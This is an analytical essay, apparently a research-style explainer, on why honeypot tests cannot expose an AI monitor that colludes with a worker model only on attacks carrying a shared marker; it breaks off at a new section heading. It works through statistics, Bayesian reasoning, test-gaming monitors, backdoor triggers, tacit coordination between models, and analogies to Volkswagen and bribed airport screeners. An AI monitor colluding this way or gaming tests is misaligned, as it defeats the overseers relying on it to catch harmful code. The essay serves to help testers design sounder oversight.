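# Why honeypot tests fail against monitors that collude only on signalled inputs

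## What a honeypot test of a monitor measures

A honeypot test checks whether an AI monitor is reliable. The monitor reads the outputs of another AI model, the worker model, and either reports or passes each one. An attack is an output meant to do harm if it goes through unnoticed, such as a program with a deliberate security hole. A honeypot is an attack that the tester fabricates and gives to the monitor to see whether the monitor reports it. The tester is whoever decides whether to rely on the monitor, usually a team of people but sometimes a trusted automated system.

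Software companies already run worker models and monitors side by side. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's coding model, Codex, writes code while a reviewer built on the same underlying model reads every pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase) inside the company. By October 2025 the reviewer also handled more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives a reason for such systems: code output per engineer there had grown 200% in a year, and human review had become a bottleneck. Anthropic runs model reviewers on nearly every pull request, though a person still has to approve the change. In these systems, the code writer is the worker model, the reviewer is the monitor, and an attack is a pull request that deliberately plants a vulnerability.

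### Why testers fabricate attacks

Suppose the reviewer has read ten thousand pull requests and reported no attack. There may have been none, or it may have missed several. Attacks are rare enough that there is usually nothing to find, and in that case an honest monitor and a useless one produce the same record.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second OpenAI system, a monitor that approves or denies the actions a coding agent tries to take outside its sandbox, the restricted environment in which it normally runs. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the monitor, which approved 713 and denied 7. A monitor that approved everything would have matched it on 713 of the 720. The approval rate shows how little the monitor disrupts people's work, which is what OpenAI uses it for,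 but it reveals almost nothing about how the monitor handles attacks. To measure safety, OpenAI used synthetic cases, because its own traffic "undersamples the long tail of possibly dangerous scenarios".

Real attacks are hard to test on because they are rare and come without labels. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, a test collection for monitors, name the lack of reliably labelled misbehaviour as the key obstacle to measuring how good monitors are. A tester could wait and collect the real cases that somebody eventually notices, but that sample would be skewed towards cases that are easy to notice. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, ran into this problem when they trained a model at OpenAI to criticise code. One of their test sets held natural bugs that a human rater had already spotted, so it left out any bugs that everyone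 had overlooked, and the bugs it did include were typically easier for people to find.

Paid contractors took working code written by ChatGPT, inserted a subtle bug, and explained the bug as if they had caught it in review. The explanation served as an answer key for the test. A tester who fabricates an attack likewise knows for certain what the monitor should have done.

The word "honeypot" comes from computer security, where it means a decoy, such as a server or database record with no legitimate use, that exposes anyone who touches it as an intruder. In a monitor test, the intruder is fake and the test examines the monitor. A decoy server that nobody touches gives its owner little information, but the monitor must give a verdict on every honeypot it reads, so each one counts as a trial. In this respect, the test is more like the "golden question" used in survey and labelling work, an item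 with a known answer that an employer mixes into an annotator's tasks to check whether the annotator is paying attention.

### Miss rate and collusion

The quantity the tester wants is the miss rate, the share of attacks of a given kind that the monitor fails to report. Yang and colleagues define it in the usual way for a yes-or-no classifier. With FN for the attacks that the monitor passes and TP for those it reports,

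$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{FN}{TP + FN}$$

The miss rate is calculated only from attacks, so a monitor that reports everything has a miss rate of zero. Yang and colleagues therefore pair each of their 1,505 bad cases with a harmless counterpart and also measure the false alarm rate, the share of harmless outputs that the monitor reports. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had twelve language models review hardware designs, each of which came in a correct and a buggy version. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the buggy versions, but it also rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. A clean honeypot record is therefore informative only if the monitor also passes most ordinary work.

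A monitor can miss an attack because it honestly fails to recognise it, or because it colludes with the worker model by passing an attack it could recognise so that the attack succeeds. The two models do not need to exchange messages to collude. Two copies of one model might share a disposition to let each other's work through.

OpenAI watches for a similar problem. Trębacz and colleagues track whether their model, which both writes and reviews code, "learns to subtly game or avoid its own checks", though they admit that no clean direct measurement exists. As a proxy, they compare how useful the reviewer is on code written by Codex and by humans. Its comments led to a change in 46% of cases when Codex had written the whole pull request and in 53% when a human had, which they regard as similar. On a set of known bugs, however, the reviewer consistently found a larger share in human-written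 code than in Codex's code. They suggest that the two kinds of code differ in how hard they are to check, which is a reasonable explanation. But a reviewer that was lenient towards its own model's code would produce the same result, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

The miss rate doesn't distinguish them either, because it counts every time the monitor fails to raise an alarm, whatever the reason. This is partly convenient for a tester, who can measure how often the monitor fails without first settling what goes on inside it.

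### What a clean pass establishes

A monitor that reports all n honeypots may still have a nonzero miss rate on such honeypots, because one that misses one in a thousand will usually report every honeypot in a short test. The result is useful for putting an upper limit on the plausible miss rate, above which the monitor would be unlikely to report all n.

Write q for the miss rate. If the honeypots are independent draws, the monitor reports any one of them with probability 1 − q, and all n of them with probability (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which a clean pass has only a 5% chance:

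$$(1-q)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$n \ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05 \approx -2.996$$

and since ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small,

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 honeypots and no miss, the bound is about 1% (0.994% without the approximation). With 30 it is about 10% (exactly, 9.5%).

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula to surgeons, some of whom were then reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even complications. A surgeon with no disasters in 300 operations may still have a disaster rate near 1%.

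The 95% means that a monitor with a miss rate of 1% or more would catch all 300 honeypots at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the miss rate is below 1%, which would depend on what the tester believed beforehand. A monitor with a miss rate of 5% would pass the test about twice in ten million attempts. One with a miss rate of 0.5% would pass 22% of the time, so the test cannot distinguish it with any confidence from a perfect monitor.

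In the hardware benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none of the 114 buggy designs that Mahmud showed it, so the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on its miss rate at 2.6%. It also rejected 13.2% of the correct designs, so some of its detections came from a general tendency to reject. A single miss raises the bound substantially. A monitor that reports 299 cases out of 300 has an upper bound of about 1.6%, compared with 1% if it reports all 300.

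Even with a bound of 1%, repeated attacks may succeed. If each attack independently has a 1% chance of getting past the monitor, a worker model that makes 69 attempts has about an even chance of getting at least one through. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what happens when the monitor reports an attempt, since one report may be enough for the tester to shut the worker model down.

The derivation requires independent honeypots, so 60 honeypots shown to the monitor five times each do not count as 300. When Mahmud drew five answers per item from three commercial models, 93 to 94% of the items got the same verdict all five times. The errors were systematic, so repeating a honeypot adds hardly anything to what the first showing revealed. Three hundred light rewordings of one attack may have much the same problem.

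### The assumption behind the bound

So far q has been the miss rate on honeypots. The tester cares about the miss rate on real attacks, and inferring that from q requires an assumption, because nothing in the algebra connects the two.

To see what it must contain, sort attacks into kinds, finely enough that the monitor has a single miss rate m_k for all attacks of kind k. Let h_k be the share of that kind among the honeypots and a_k its share among real attacks. Then

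$$q_{\text{honeypots}} = \sum_k h_k m_k \qquad q_{\text{real}} = \sum_k a_k m_k$$

The 3/n bound limits the left-hand sum. It also limits the right-hand sum if the shares match wherever the miss rates differ. This means that honeypots must resemble real attacks in every feature that affects the monitor's verdict, though they can differ in other features. The tester seldom knows which features affect the verdict.

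The mix of kinds of attack can matter a great deal. On synthetic prompt injections (planted text that tries to redirect an agent), the sandbox monitor of Trębacz and colleagues correctly denied 99.3% of cases in three attack categories. When they added categories such as destructive deletion and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. Part of the difference is a dispute about labels, since the monitor rated most of the missed cases as not serious enough to block, and researchers often agreed.

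Fabricated honeypots can be easier or harder to catch than real failures. On 42 hardware designs, Mahmud compared bugs produced by a code-writing model with synthetic ones, made by changing a single operator in correct code. The twelve reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 synthetic ones (1.8%), so honeypots made like the synthetic bugs would have understated the miss rate by a factor of three. The paper is a single-author preprint and the bugs were ordinary faults, not attacks, but the comparison holds the design and its correct version fixed, which removes the most obvious alternative explanation. In the study by McAleese and colleagues, contractors who created bugs were asked to check that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three tries. These bugs were more severe than natural ones and harder for humans to catch, and McAleese and colleagues write that they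 are "not from the natural distribution of model errors".

The same requirement applies to tests of human annotators. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that golden questions must have answers that are known with certainty and must share the format and distribution of the ordinary items. In an experiment with 90 annotators, they compared such questions with obvious attention checks, such as "Please select the first option". The difference in the quality of other work between annotators who passed and those who failed was larger for the realistic questions than for the attention checks. Monitors that can recognise tests, like people, may give verdicts that depend on whether an item is visibly a test.

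A honeypot test can underestimate a reviewer's miss rate even when the reviewer isn't acting in bad faith. For example, a reviewer that saw little Perl, an older programming language, in training might catch every attack written in Python but miss 40% of those written in Perl. A tester who writes 300 honeypots could easily write them all in Python. McAleese and colleagues, for instance, kept only answers that were at least half Python by line count. The reviewer would report all 300, and the tester would conclude that its miss rate is below about 1%. The true rate would be 0.1 × 40%, or 4%, if one real attack in ten were in Perl and the rest in Python, and 40% if the worker model wrote only Perl.

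More honeypots of the same sort do not help. Using 3,000 in Python tightens the bound to 0.1%, but the bound still applies only to Python, and the true miss rate is unchanged.

It helps to apply the 3/n rule to each language separately. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that the limit works for subgroups of patients, such as those defined by age or sex, and it works the same way for programming languages. The test included no Perl honeypots, so n is zero for Perl and the chance of a clean pass is (1 − q)^0, which equals 1 for every miss rate q below 1. The test therefore excludes no miss rate for Perl. A clean pass on thirty Perl honeypots would lower the bound for that language to about 10%, and a reviewer with a true miss rate of 40% would almost certainly miss at least one of them. To add these honeypots,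 the tester only has to think of Perl. That is much easier than thinking of the marker that silences a signalled colluder, a monitor that is honest about every attack except those carrying an agreed marker.

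## Why a monitor that is silent only on marked attacks passes every honeypot

A signalled colluder reports attacks that carry no marker and passes every other input. The marker is a feature of the input that the monitor treats as a signal to stay silent. The argument below holds whatever that feature is.

An honest monitor and a signalled colluder differ only on marked attacks, which the honest monitor reports and the colluder passes. Both report unmarked attacks, and both pass harmless inputs, marked or not. They therefore have the same false alarm rate, so the harmless counterparts that expose a monitor which reports everything can't distinguish between them.

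Real monitors make mistakes, and the comparison should allow for that. Write r(x) for the probability that an honest monitor reports the attack x. The signalled colluder reports x with probability

$$\begin{cases} r(x) & \text{if } x \text{ carries no marker} \\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ carries the marker} \end{cases}$$

The signalled colluder has the same miss rate as the honest monitor on each type of unmarked attack, not only on average. If the honest monitor misses 40% of attacks written in Perl, the colluder also misses 40% of unmarked attacks written in Perl.

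The same pattern occurs in backdoored models, where an input feature called a trigger switches on hidden behaviour. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) describes the standard case, an image classifier trained on poisoned data. It labels clean pictures normally but puts every picture containing the trigger into a class that the attacker chose. In a signalled colluder, the marker is the trigger and "pass" is the chosen class.

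*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) represents a model's output as f(x) = g(x, z(x)), where z(x) is 1 if x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. It defines the hidden condition as "unobservable" if g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) are identical for every input without the trigger. A monitor that colludes only on signalled inputs meets this definition by construction.

### Three monitors on the same honeypots

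Unlike the signalled colluder, an indiscriminate colluder stays silent on some share of all attacks, marked or not. Suppose it stays silent on 20% of attacks and reports the rest without error. Suppose also that an honest monitor misses 0.5% of attacks through ordinary error, and that the signalled colluder misses unmarked attacks at the same rate. The tester gives all three monitors 20 honeypots and then 300, all independent and unmarked.

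| | Honest monitor | Indiscriminate colluder | Signalled colluder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate on unmarked honeypots | 0.5% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Chance of reporting all 20 | 90% | 1.2% | 90% |
| Average number missed out of 20 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Chance of reporting all 300 | 22% | about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ | 22% |
| Average number missed out of 300 | 1.5 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Miss rate on marked attacks | 0.5% | 20% | 100% |

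The indiscriminate colluder reports all 20 honeypots with probability 0.8^20, or about 1.2%, so even a short test will usually expose it. The figures for the honest monitor and the signalled colluder differ only in the last row, for which the tester has no data.

A signalled colluder reports as many honeypots as an honest monitor of equal skill would, so it may miss some unless that monitor never errs. The two monitors pass equally often at any pass mark, whether the tester demands a perfect record or tolerates three misses in 300.

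The indiscriminate colluder, which the test catches, is also less useful to a hostile worker model than the signalled colluder. If the worker model attacks five times, an indiscriminate colluder lets all five attacks through with probability 0.2^5, about 0.03%, whereas a signalled colluder lets all five through for certain if they carry the marker.

### What a clean record does to a suspicion

Suppose the tester starts with a 10% suspicion that the monitor is a signalled colluder (C) and otherwise takes it to be honest (H). Bayes' rule gives the effect of a test result E on that suspicion. In the ratio form set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004), it reads

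$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid H)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(H)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under each hypothesis. According to the encyclopedia entry, evidence influences the comparison only through this ratio. For a clean record on 300 unmarked honeypots,

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(H \mid E)} = \frac{0.222}{0.222} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = \frac{1}{9}$$

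Odds of one to nine are a probability of 10%, the same as before the test. With 3,000 honeypots, both likelihoods would be far smaller but still equal. They would also be equal if the monitor missed four honeypots out of 300. The tester should then think less of the monitor's skill, but still put the probability of signalled collusion at 10%.

If we also start with a 10% suspicion that the monitor colludes indiscriminately, 20 clean reports lower it to 0.14%, because the likelihood ratio is 0.0115/0.905, or about 0.013.

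If a tester initially gives an 80% probability that the monitor is honest, 10% that it colludes indiscriminately and 10% that it colludes only on signalled inputs, then 20 clean reports change these to 88.8%, 0.14% and 11.1%. The probability of signalled collusion rises even though the test found nothing against the monitor, because the probability removed from indiscriminate collusion is split between the other two hypotheses in their original ratio of eight to one. The tester is right to trust the monitor more overall, but none of the added trust comes from ruling out a marker.

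The same conclusion follows without prior probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* describes the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account, in which a result supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis has passed a severe test. A test is severe if it would very probably have given a worse result had the hypothesis been false. A clean record on 20 honeypots is good evidence that the monitor doesn't stay silent on a fifth of all attacks, because a monitor that did would miss at least one honeypot 98.8% of the time. The same record isn't good evidence that the monitor has no marker, since a monitor with one would miss a honeypot only 9.5% of the time, exactly as often as an honest monitor. Using more honeypots raises that figure equally for both.

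Testers can also choose each honeypot based on earlier verdicts, for example by following up any kind of attack on which the monitor seemed hesitant. Srivastava shows that this doesn't help as long as no query contains the trigger. The safe and unsafe models give the same distribution of answers to the first query, so the tester chooses the second query in the same way for both, and the same reasoning applies to every later query. The two transcripts therefore have the same distribution, and a tester who began with even odds on whether the model is safe still has even odds at the end. The paper is a single-author preprint with some weak passages, but this step is short enough to check by hand.

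A tester who has to estimate the risk can be far off. Suppose every real attack carries the marker. The monitor then misses 0.5% of real attacks if it is honest and 100% if it is a signalled colluder, so any single estimate is wrong by at least 49.75 percentage points for one of the two. This minimum error is half the gap between the two miss rates in this simple case, while Srivastava's general theorem guarantees an error of at least a quarter of the gap.

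### Penalties and training

Penalising each missed honeypot, for example by replacing the monitor or lowering its reward, does not deter signalled collusion. With a penalty of c per miss, the honest monitor and the signalled colluder each have an expected penalty of 1.5c over 300 honeypots, compared with 60c for the indiscriminate colluder. Raising c therefore discourages indiscriminate collusion, but it never makes the signalled colluder's expected penalty higher than the honest monitor's. Even a monitor that cared only about avoiding penalties would have no reason to give up its rule of staying silent only on marked attacks.

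Unlike a penalty for missing honeypots, a penalty for missing real attacks would apply to marked attacks. But the tester can only impose it after learning about the attack in some other way, from a second monitor or from the harm itself, so it depends on the independent check that the monitor was supposed to provide.

A tester can also train a monitor on honeypots, adjusting its parameters so that it reports more of them. Training scores the monitor on its outputs, and on unmarked honeypots a signalled colluder's outputs match an honest monitor's, so both get the same score. If the tester trains many candidate monitors and keeps the best, signalled colluders will be kept as often as honest monitors of the same skill.

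Training on unmarked honeypots could still weaken or remove the rule of staying silent on marked attacks. The same training can change two models differently even if their outputs are identical, because the changes also depend on how each model computes those outputs. If a monitor misses 0.5% of unmarked honeypots, the changes that fix those misses could weaken the rule by accident. Training might also favour simpler rules, and "report every attack" is simpler than "report every attack unless it is marked". Identical outputs therefore show only that the score never penalises the rule and that training on unmarked honeypots need not remove it. Whether training tends to remove such rules in practice has to be tested, and researchers have done so on models with deliberately planted triggers.

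### What the argument proves

If a monitor behaves like an honest one on every input in the test, the results cannot distinguish it from an honest one, however many inputs there are. This doesn't prove that any monitor is silent only on marked attacks. Srivastava likewise writes that the theorems concern worst-case models and "do not imply typical trained models exhibit latent conditioning", the paper's term for a hidden condition of this kind.

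One could object that the argument proves too much, because for any test, somebody can invent a hypothesis that fits all the results but predicts something different in untested cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Nelson Goodman's example of the colour "grue". A thing is grue if somebody observes it before some future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". Nobody worries that the remaining emeralds are blue, so an objector could ask why we should worry that a monitor that passes every honeypot will stay silent on marked attacks.

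The objection is correct about the logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is easy to invent hypotheses that make any body of evidence certain, and that only their low prior probability can rule them out. The same applies to the hypothesis that a monitor colludes only when it sees a marker. Honeypots without the marker cannot make this hypothesis less probable relative to the hypothesis that the monitor is honest, so the only reason to dismiss it would be that it was implausible before testing.

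A signalled colluder is more plausible than grue emeralds. No known process would make emeralds turn out blue after a given date, whereas a signalled colluder needs only a model that can recognise a feature of its input and make its verdict depend on it, which is the same sort of thing the model does when it detects attacks. The backdoored image classifiers show that a trained model can behave this way when somebody makes it do so. They don't show how likely the behaviour is in a monitor that nobody tampered with, and 10% was an arbitrary starting figure. A tester who started at 0.1% would stay at 0.1%, and the argument gives that tester no reason to worry more.

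Peter Achinstein's response to the grue puzzle, also described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies to the monitor. In his view, observations support a general claim only if they are varied enough to include the different kinds of case it covers. The claim that the monitor reports both marked and unmarked attacks covers two kinds of case, and a test with unmarked honeypots samples only one of them.

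### The five premises

For a clean honeypot record to coexist with a monitor that lets real attacks through in this way, five things must be true:

1. The worker model and the monitor share the marker.
2. The worker model puts the marker on its real attacks.
3. The monitor can read the marker.
4. No honeypot carries the marker.
5. The monitor is otherwise honest.

Each is open to a serious objection, and the meaning of a clean record changes depending on which one fails.

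Sharing a marker is perhaps the hardest of these to arrange. Two models with nothing in common would have to settle on the same feature out of an enormous number of candidates, with no chance to agree on it. They would therefore need either a common origin, such as descent from the same underlying model, or some contact with each other. A tester who picks a monitor from an unrelated family and keeps it away from the worker model has good reason to doubt that the two share a marker.

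*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well models coordinate without communicating. It tested more than 20 models on games in which players win by independently giving the same answer, such as the same number between 1 and 100. The main experiment used 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in different orders. The score is based on the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so that random choice scores about 1.

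The models coordinated better than people when told simply to pick an answer. When told to coordinate, they stayed competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Using models from one family raised the score substantially because their answers were less diverse. This is relevant to systems like OpenAI's, where the code writer and the reviewer share an underlying model.

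But in the same study, Aharon and colleagues warn that two individually competent models can fail to coordinate because a different option stands out to each. More reasoning didn't reliably help. One model often wrote increasingly elaborate justifications and then chose arbitrarily. The games are also much easier than collusion would be, because the players know that they are in a coordination game and choose from a short list. A worker model and a monitor would have to recognise the situation unprompted and choose from an open-ended set of features. The results make the premise more believable for closely related models than for unrelated ones, but they do not show that either kind could settle on a marker.

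If the models don't share the marker, the monitor reports both the honeypots and the real attacks, because none of them carries the feature that would keep it silent. The clean record is then an accurate guide to real attacks, at least as far as collusion is concerned. But the tester can't tell from the record whether the models share the marker.

A shared marker silences the monitor only when the worker model uses it. An attack might come from a worker model that isn't colluding, such as one hijacked by text an outsider planted, and there would then be no reason for the attack to carry the marker. The worker model might also use the marker inconsistently, or not know that the monitor would respond to it. The monitor handles unmarked attacks as well as an honest monitor would, so the honeypot record remains valid for them.

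Honeypots can mislead the tester about the overall miss rate even if only some real attacks carry the marker. If one real attack in ten carries it, the real miss rate in the running example is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 0.5%, or about 10.5%. That is roughly ten times the 1% upper limit that a clean record on 300 honeypots appears to give. But the monitor would report nearly all of the unmarked attacks. If the worker model omitted the marker that often, the tester would soon learn of the danger from real work, even though the honeypots had not revealed it.

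The monitor must also be able to read the marker when it gives its verdict. It may see the worker model's output only after other software has shortened or reformatted it, and it may be a smaller model that overlooks details the worker model can produce. If the marker is lost or overlooked, the monitor reports a marked attack at its usual rate, and the honeypot record is again accurate. If the monitor reads the marker half the time, it misses about half of the marked attacks, which no unmarked honeypot will reveal. This premise is especially relevant to testers because they control what happens to an input before the monitor sees it.

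The premise that no honeypot carries the marker could fail by chance. With enough honeypots, one might carry it by accident, and the monitor would fail to report that attack. The likelihood depends on how common the marker is in the tester's material. If this happens once in a test of 300 honeypots, the tester sees one extra miss. An honest monitor with a miss rate of 0.5% misses 1.5 out of 300 on average, so the total looks unremarkable and the tester will probably attribute the extra miss to ordinary error.

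The result of each honeypot is more informative than the total number of misses. If the monitor misses an attack every time it is repeated, but always reports other attacks of the same kind, ordinary error becomes a less convincing explanation. A tester who only counts misses could come across the marker and not notice.

The remaining premise, that the monitor behaves exactly like an honest one except on marked attacks, is an idealization, and a real colluder could easily fall short of it. It might sometimes mistake an unmarked attack for a marked one, or also let through attacks that merely resemble marked ones. Suppose this raises its miss rate on unmarked honeypots from 0.5% to 1.5%. It would then report all 300 only 1.1% of the time, against 22% for the honest monitor. With this difference of one percentage point in miss rates, a clean record would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.05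 and would lower the 10% suspicion to roughly 0.5%, making an otherwise uninformative test quite informative.

This may be the best objection to the whole argument, but it works only if the tester knows how often an honest monitor of the same ability would err. Without that baseline, a miss rate of 1.5% could belong to a colluding monitor or to a slightly less capable honest one. A clean record would be evidence against both, and the tester could not tell from a few misses which one had produced them.

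A leak might also appear in the confidence scores or written explanations that many monitors give, since these carry more information than a yes-or-no verdict. *Prompting the Unseen* sets out a detection problem of this sort for image classifiers. The defender cannot look inside the model or see its training data, and can only query it and read the confidence it assigns to each class, with the help of a small set of clean examples. If the queries never contain the trigger, the method can work only if the backdoor leaves some trace in the model's confidence on other inputs. Srivastava's worst-case models, by definition, leave no trace. Srivastava's preprint also includes a result for models that leak a little, but its formula falls to zero in the case where it is supposed to agree with the main theorem, so it is not a reliable guide to how much a small leak helps the defender.

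If the monitor does leak, honeypots without the marker provide some evidence about signalled collusion, and the larger the leak, the more evidence they provide. Testers therefore have good reason to keep the monitor's scores and explanations as well as its verdicts, and to compare them with those of other monitors of similar ability. A difference would be a reason to investigate further, but finding none would be reassuring only to the extent that a colluding monitor would have been likely to show one.

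## The difference between recognising a test and recognising a marker

A monitor can also pass honeypot tests by recognising that they are tests. This is easy to confuse with signalled collusion, because in both cases the monitor reports the honeypots and lets real attacks through. But a monitor that recognises tests lets attacks through unless it detects a test, while one that colludes on a signal reports attacks unless it detects the marker. Fixing one failure may therefore leave the other unchanged.

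A monitor is test-gaming if it reports the attacks it takes for tests and passes the ones it takes for real. It stays silent by default and reports an attack only when it sees signs of a test, whereas a signalled colluder is honest by default and misbehaves only when it sees the marker.

A monitor that games tests colludes by default, so if it sees no sign of a test in a honeypot, it stays silent and the tester catches it. But a monitor that colludes only when it sees a marker will report an unmarked honeypot, as an honest monitor would.

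### Four kinds of honeypot

Suppose the monitor reviews pull requests. A crude honeypot might be a twenty-line program with a glaring security hole, sent without the project it supposedly belongs to. A realistic one might place the same hole in a change to a working codebase, with a normal description and history. Either can be marked or unmarked. If the monitor always recognises the crude ones as tests and never recognises the realistic ones, the four combinations expose the following monitors:

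| | Crude honeypot | Realistic honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | Neither | Test-gaming monitor |
| Marked | Signalled colluder | Both |

Making unmarked honeypots more realistic makes them harder to recognise as tests. That is enough to catch a monitor that behaves well only when it recognises a test, but not one that colludes only when it sees a marker, because that monitor reports every unmarked honeypot, however realistic.

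A third monitor, the two-cue colluder, lets an attack through only if the attack carries the marker and doesn't look like a test. It reports unmarked honeypots and any marked ones crude enough to recognise as tests, so only a realistic, marked honeypot exposes it.

In practice a monitor will recognise some honeypots and not others. Let t be the probability that it takes a honeypot for a test, and let m be the share of honeypots that carry the marker. Ignore ordinary errors, and assume that marked honeypots are as easy to recognise as unmarked ones. The expected share of honeypots that each monitor misses is then

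$$\begin{aligned} \text{test-gaming monitor:} &\quad 1-t \\ \text{signalled colluder:} &\quad m \\ \text{two-cue colluder:} &\quad m(1-t) \end{aligned}$$

Making honeypots more realistic lowers t, but t doesn't appear in the second line. If no honeypot carries the marker, m is zero, so the second and third lines are also zero, whatever the value of t.

Suppose the monitor recognises 90% of honeypots. Thirty unmarked honeypots then have a 96% chance of catching a test-gaming monitor at least once, and no chance of catching the signalled colluder or the two-cue colluder. If all thirty carry the marker, the signalled colluder fails to flag any of them, and the two-cue colluder has a 96% chance of being caught at least once. That chance falls to 26% if the two-cue colluder recognises 99% of honeypots, so a tester who knew the marker but wrote obvious honeypots could easily conclude that the monitor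 wasn't colluding.

A realistic, marked honeypot catches all three monitors, but to tell them apart the tester also needs honeypots that are crude, unmarked or both. A monitor that misses realistic honeypots whether or not they are marked is probably gaming the test, while one that misses marked honeypots whether they are realistic or crude is probably responding to the marker. More realistic honeypots would give an accurate miss rate for the first monitor but not for the second, so the two need different remedies.

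### Whether an unmarked honeypot can be realistic

One could object that this distinction is only verbal. If every real attack carries the marker, a honeypot without it isn't perfectly realistic. On this view, a monitor that colludes only on signalled inputs is a test-gaming monitor with an unusually good way of spotting tests.

Testers make honeypots realistic by finding and fixing whatever seems fake. An unmarked honeypot differs by definition from the attacks a signalled colluder lets through, but it may have nothing fake to fix. It could be a genuine attack that an unrelated intruder wrote last year. A test-gaming monitor would let this attack through because it would have no reason to suspect a test, whereas a signalled colluder would report it because the intruder didn't know the marker. "Realistic" here therefore means that the monitor can't tell the honeypot from a real attack by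 someone outside the collusion.

Copying real attacks doesn't solve the problem either if the tester copies the ones the monitor reported. A monitor that colludes only on signalled inputs reports only unmarked attacks, so the tester's copies would also lack the marker.

### Volkswagen's test-recognising software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-documented case of test-gaming. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emission controls on only during the test. About 590,000 vehicles of model years 2009 to 2016 had this software. They met the standards in the laboratory, but in normal driving they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level.

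Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests without needing a secret signal. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the agency's violation notice, which lists steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure among the inputs. According to the notice, these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". Repeating the same procedure would have produced good results every time.

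A realistic test exposed the cars. Researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars over varied routes with portable measuring equipment on board (Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna, 2014). One Volkswagen exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20 (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). The researchers only had to drive the cars in a way that didn't resemble the official test; they didn't need to know which inputs the software used.

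If the cars had cut their emission controls only after the driver performed some agreed action, they would have run cleanly on those same routes.

### Gold questions that workers recognise

Human annotators can also learn to recognise tests. Golden questions, also called gold questions, are planted among their tasks and are supposed to blend in with ordinary work. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) note in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* that a small pool of gold questions causes trouble when the questions recur and workers flag them. Workers can recognise a question by its repetition even when its wording is natural.

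A tester who reuses honeypots runs the same risk if the monitor keeps any memory of earlier inputs, or if old honeypots end up in its training data. Fresh honeypots remove this cue. Hettiachchi and colleagues mention a method for generating gold questions with a program, which makes a larger pool practical. That helps against annotators who behave well only on questions they recognise, but it wouldn't help against an annotator who had agreed to mislabel one client's items and labelled everything else carefully.

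### Airport screeners who recognised couriers

Bribed screeners at Los Angeles International Airport behaved much like signalled colluders. The Department of Justice's *T.S.A. Screeners at LAX Arrested on Federal Drug Trafficking and Corruption Charges* (2012) alleged that screeners took up to $2,400 at a time to let suitcases full of drugs through the X-ray machines. The organiser, a former screener, later pleaded guilty to a drug-trafficking conspiracy and, according to the US Drug Enforcement Administration's *Corrupt TSA Screener Who Allowed Drugs Through LAX Checkpoints Sentenced* (2014), was the last of seven defendants to receive a prison sentence. He had arranged for couriers and screeners to meet beforehand so that they would recognise each other and the courier would join the right lane.

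The courier's identity was therefore the marker. Neither press release mentions tests with fabricated threats, but the screener would have had no reason to let one through and, with a job to protect, a good reason to stop it. An inspector with a replica weapon in an ordinary suitcase, however well disguised, would not have been the person the screener was expecting.

Two incidents in the indictment match other parts of the argument. One courier went to the wrong checkpoint with almost five kilograms of cocaine, and officers outside the scheme seized it. The marker worked only on screeners who shared it. In the last incident, the organiser and a screener allegedly agreed with a confidential DEA source to let about eight pounds of methamphetamine through. The screener did so, then collected the second half of a $1,200 fee.

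That operation was in effect a realistic, marked honeypot. It was marked because the source had made the arrangement in advance, as a real client would. It had to be realistic because a screener who suspected a police operation would presumably have stopped the bag. Investigators could run it only because they had found a way into the scheme, whereas someone testing an AI monitor usually starts without knowing whether a scheme exists.

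In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former TSA Officer Indicted for Allegedly Allowing Marijuana-Laden Baggage to Pass*, prosecutors allege a similar arrangement, in which another officer at the same airport took at least $500 a time to clear checked bags filled with marijuana. If the allegation is true, that officer too could have properly screened every bag that came without a bribe.

### A scanner that reported test cases for the wrong reason

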